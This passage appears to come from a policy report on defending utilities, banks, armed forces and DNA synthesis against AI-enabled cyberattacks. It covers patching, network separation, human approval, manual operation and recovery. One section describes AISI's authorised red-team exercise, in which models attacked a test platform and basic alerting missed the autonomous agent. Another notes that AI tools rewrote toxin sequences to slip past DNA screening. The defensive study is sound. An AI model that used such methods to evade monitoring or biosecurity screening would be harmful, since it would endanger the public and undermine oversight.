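The backlog is worst where testing is slow. A plant that runs around the clock may have only one planned shutdown a year, and the manufacturer of its controllers may have to approve a patch before the plant can install it. An untested patch that stops a pump could do as much harm as an intruder. Thapa and colleagues point out that research on AI security often assumes controlled test environments, while infrastructure operators have short testing windows and old equipment that must keep running.

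Many banks keep their ledgers on programs that are decades old. Hundreds of other programs may rely on the way one of these behaves, including its oddities, and the people who wrote it may have retired. A mistake in a patch could corrupt every customer's balance. The ESRB adds that the designers of such systems often didn't have security in mind, and that rules requiring banks to test and document changes can slow urgent repairs.

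Before a weapon's software is patched, engineers have to show that the patch doesn't affect flying, steering or firing. Someone then has to install it on every aircraft or ship, some of which may be on operations. Vehicles of the same type may also run different versions of the software. The contractor may hold the source code, in which case the armed force can't write the patch itself.

Finding flaws faster does little to protect any of these systems until their owners can also test and install repairs faster. In the meantime, owners can keep intruders away from the systems.

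### What defenders have gained from AI

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute spent two weeks trying leading models on a test copy of its own research platform. The staff assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data.

The staff tried three methods. They had a model review the source code, let a model attack the test copy on its own, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each of its actions. The second and third methods both uncovered a serious, previously unknown misconfiguration. An ordinary user could chain five steps to impersonate other users and read their data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150, and the whole project used less than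 £1,000 worth of model time. AISI fixed the misconfiguration and several other problems, including weaknesses in its software supply chain.

Source code review was easy to start but took the most human time. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some reports described choices AISI had made deliberately. Only people who knew the platform well could sort the reports, the same bottleneck as in the queue.

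The exercise also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, such as repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials. Defenders who attack a copy of their own system can therefore find gaps in their monitoring as well as software flaws.

This is good evidence that defenders can gain, but the case is favourable because AISI has expert staff and a modern cloud platform that it can change quickly. A water company that found the same number of flaws in its controllers might have nobody to check the reports and no chance to install repairs for months. AISI also doesn't estimate how many flaws the models missed. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar case study, done with AISI.

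The European Banking Authority found that some banks also already use leading AI models to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026). Yong (2026) writes in *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that AI can also help defenders detect threats and respond to incidents faster. Faster detection and response don't depend on patching, so they could help owners of old equipment too.

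### Fewer ways in, and links that run one way

Disconnecting an old controller from the internet is often the cheapest way to protect it. This would have stopped many of the attacks on American water systems, and it works against both skilled models and simple scripts. But it is hard to find every connection, such as a modem that a contractor installed years ago.

Separating networks limits what an intruder can reach after getting in. If a company with 1,000 computers puts them all on one network, an infected machine can try to connect to the other 999. If the company divides them into 20 groups of 50 and blocks traffic between the groups, the infected machine can try only 49. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), an ECB letter to banks' chief executives, recommends dividing networks this way and assuming that intruders will get through the outer defences.

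Firewalls and other barriers between networks also run software, so AI models may find flaws in them. A one-way data link avoids this problem. In a common design, one side has a light transmitter and the other has only a receiver, so data has no physical path back. A plant can use the link to send pressure readings to the office, but nobody in the office can use it to send a command back.

Classified military networks often use the same device in the opposite direction, to bring in weather reports and software updates without letting secrets out. The link stops a thief from sending files out, but it doesn't stop a malicious file from coming in. It therefore protects a classified network mainly against theft, rather than mainly against sabotage as it does at a plant.

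An engineer can't use a one-way link to repair a machine remotely or install a patch. Someone has to carry the patch in or open another connection, and attackers can exploit either. A one-way link therefore makes a plant harder to break into but may also slow repairs, which is usually worthwhile for a controller that is rarely patched anyway.

With one-way links, Colonial Pipeline might have been more confident that the attack could not spread from its office computers to the pipeline's controls, but it would still have lost the office computers.

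### Approval by a person

Armed forces combine separation with human authorisation of dangerous actions. Launching an American land-based nuclear missile requires more than one officer, so an intruder who controlled one officer's console could not launch it from that console alone. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

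Rules for other weapons are looser. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't apply to cyber operations, so it doesn't require a person to approve what a hacking agent does.

Human approval is a strong safeguard only if the person can check the facts independently, as American officers did during the false missile alarm of 1979. An officer who sees only a falsified radar picture may approve an attack on an airliner.

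The number of approval requests also matters. An officer who spends two minutes on each of 200 requests a day will need almost seven hours to get through them. With that workload, people start approving requests without reading them. Commanders can reduce the load by letting software take easily reversed actions without approval, such as isolating an office laptop, and requiring approval for firing a weapon or disconnecting a warning sensor. Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI systems inside critical infrastructure, with narrow permissions, a way to undo changes, and human approval at set points.

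The main drawback is delay. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile, so navies allow some defensive weapons to fire automatically. The safety of these weapons depends more on keeping intruders out and on physical limits, such as a switch that disconnects the weapon from its firing circuit.

### Running a utility by hand

An independent safety system helps only if an intruder who has taken over a plant's ordinary controls can't change the safety system too. The safety controllers at the Saudi petrochemical plant attacked in 2017 had a physical key switch to block changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. Locking it would have cost nothing and could have stopped even a highly skilled attacker.

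Safety systems often protect people and equipment by stopping the plant. To keep water or electricity flowing, the operator needs staff who can run the equipment without its computers, as crews did in Ukraine in 2015 and Minnesota in 2026.

Manual operation takes a lot of people. Suppose a water company has 40 unstaffed pumping stations, each of which needs a visit every four hours, and a visit takes one hour including travel. The company needs ten people on duty at all times, or 30 a day over three shifts. A company that automated its stations so that eight people could run them can't keep this up for long, but it could keep the most important stations running if it had decided in advance which to prioritize.

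The equipment must also allow manual control. Some modern machines have no handwheel or local switch, and some processes change too fast for a person to control. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, switched parts of its business to manual work after a ransomware attack in March 2019. Its staff used paper instructions and kept many plants running, but some production stopped and the attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

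Operators can find such problems only by practising. In a useful exercise, they would disconnect the control room without warning during a quiet period and measure how long staff could keep the service going. Managers may resist because the exercise could interrupt supply, but it's better to discover a missing handwheel in a drill than during an attack.

### Rebuilding a bank

A bank can't run its payments by hand, so it needs a way to rebuild its computers after an attack. British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery plans, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). These plans use systems that are completely independent of the bank's main technology and can take over if an attacker has compromised it. Reuters' sources said the systems are expensive to build and maintain.

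An ordinary backup is not enough to recover from an intrusion. An intruder with an administrator's password can delete a backup kept on the same network. If the intruder got in three weeks before anyone noticed, last night's copy may contain the intruder's software. A bank can install its programs from trusted originals and restore only the customer data, after checking it against other institutions' records. It also has to repair the flaw that let the intruder in, or the intruder can use it again on the restored computers.

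The shipping company Maersk needed luck to recover from the NotPetya worm in 2017. The worm wiped the servers around the world that controlled access to the company's network, except for one in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the worm arrived. With the data on that server, Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in roughly ten days. The company had backups of much of its other data but had not planned for losing all its access servers at once. A full rehearsal could have exposed that gap.

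The ECB has gone further than other major central banks in demanding such preparations. On 7 July 2026 it wrote to the 110 banks it directly supervises, giving them until 31 October to submit action plans, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). It told them to patch faster, improve monitoring and check their suppliers in the short term, and to replace unsupported technology and regularly test their backup and restoration arrangements over a longer period.

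The Bank of England preferred to work with banks informally. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called the ECB's warning sensible but said "It's not about issuing edicts", according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. A deadline gives managers a reason to spend money on recovery, but it can also encourage banks to write a plan to satisfy the supervisor and then neglect it. The ECB postponed a separate survey of banks' technology from September to February to free people for this work, which suggests it knows staff time is scarce.

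The deadline has passed, but its effect is still unclear. In November, the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) told finance ministers that supervisors were assessing the plans to find areas for improvement and would share good practices. At the hearing on 1 December, Buch still described that assessment as future work. The ECB has not published how many banks met the deadline or how many can rebuild their systems.

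The ECB's annual review found deficiencies in cybersecurity, management of outside suppliers or technology controls at 92% of the banks it supervises (Europa Press, *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar*, 2026). Nearly three-quarters of lenders received poor supervisory scores (Walker, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, 2026). The 92% may include minor problems, so it doesn't show how many banks attackers could bring down, but it suggests that many banks still had significant weaknesses to fix when they wrote their plans. The ECB intends to carry out on-site inspections and simulated attacks, which will be better evidence than the plans themselves.

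Recovery can't undo a theft, and it helps with an outage only if it is fast enough. A bank that takes two weeks to restore its ledger may lose its depositors even if it recovers every record.

### Screening DNA orders and customers

Correlated capability involves no break-in, so none of the eight measures in the table limits it. To limit it, defenders need a barrier between the knowledge and the physical work.

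DNA-order screening is one such barrier. If a DNA company's software matches an order to a dangerous organism or toxin, a specialist looks at what the sequence does and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The company also checks the customer's identity and institution. These checks work whether the customer's idea came from a textbook, a stolen file or an AI model.

Many of the largest DNA synthesis companies have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but screening costs money and they compete with companies that don't do it. A buyer could also divide an order among several companies so that none sees the whole sequence. To catch this, companies would need to share information about suspicious orders. Buyers could also make short pieces of DNA on their own machines. To limit this, machine makers would have to screen customers or build checks into the machines.

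AI can weaken screening. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several screening organisations reported that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of toxic proteins so that some screening programs missed them. The makers of most of those programs issued updates that caught far more of the rewritten sequences, though not all. Screening software therefore needs regular repair too, and better models may produce new sequences that evade it. Human review of customers is less exposed to this problem, although an attacker using a stolen account at a respected university could deceive the reviewers.

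Legal requirements for screening are patchy. A US framework issued in 2024 required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen, but it didn't bind companies whose customers used private money. In May 2025 a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. A bill introduced in the US Senate in early 2026 would require DNA companies to screen. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening across the European Union if the EU's lawmakers adopt it.

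Even universal screening would not stop an attacker from stealing an organism from a laboratory or collecting one from nature. Cloud laboratories could add another barrier by checking their customers and the experiments they order. Better disease surveillance, protective equipment and faster vaccine production would limit the harm from an outbreak, whatever its cause, much as recovery plans limit the harm from an attack on a bank.

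### Small operators and shared suppliers

Many of these measures cost nearly as much for a small organisation as for a large one. If a monitoring service costs €2 million a year, that is 0.02% of income for a bank that earns €10 billion and 4% for one that earns €50 million. The ESRB expects smaller institutions to bear a disproportionate burden for this reason, and because they struggle to attract specialists. It suggests that financial firms extend their existing joint initiatives to include the use of AI models. Small water companies could likewise share a security team, though each would still need its own staff to operate the valves.

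Some protections are cheap enough for anyone. A small utility can change default passwords, disconnect controllers from the internet, keep a copy of its control programs in a locked cupboard, and practise running a pump by hand. These steps don't require an AI model, and they would stop many of the attacks that small utilities suffer.

Outside suppliers are harder to deal with because a bank can't patch their computers. Buch told the European Parliament that about 40% of the disruptions euro area banks report under EU rules involve outside suppliers, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis. A large supplier can afford better security than most of its customers, but its failure can affect them all at once.

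Recovery plans can hide the same dependence. Ten banks may each have a backup site, then discover during an attack that all ten sites use the same cloud company, or that all ten banks have booked the same specialists to rebuild their systems. Each bank's plan would pass a test run alone, because the bank would have the supplier to itself. Supervisors could find the problem by having several banks rehearse recovery at the same time, with the shared supplier unavailable.
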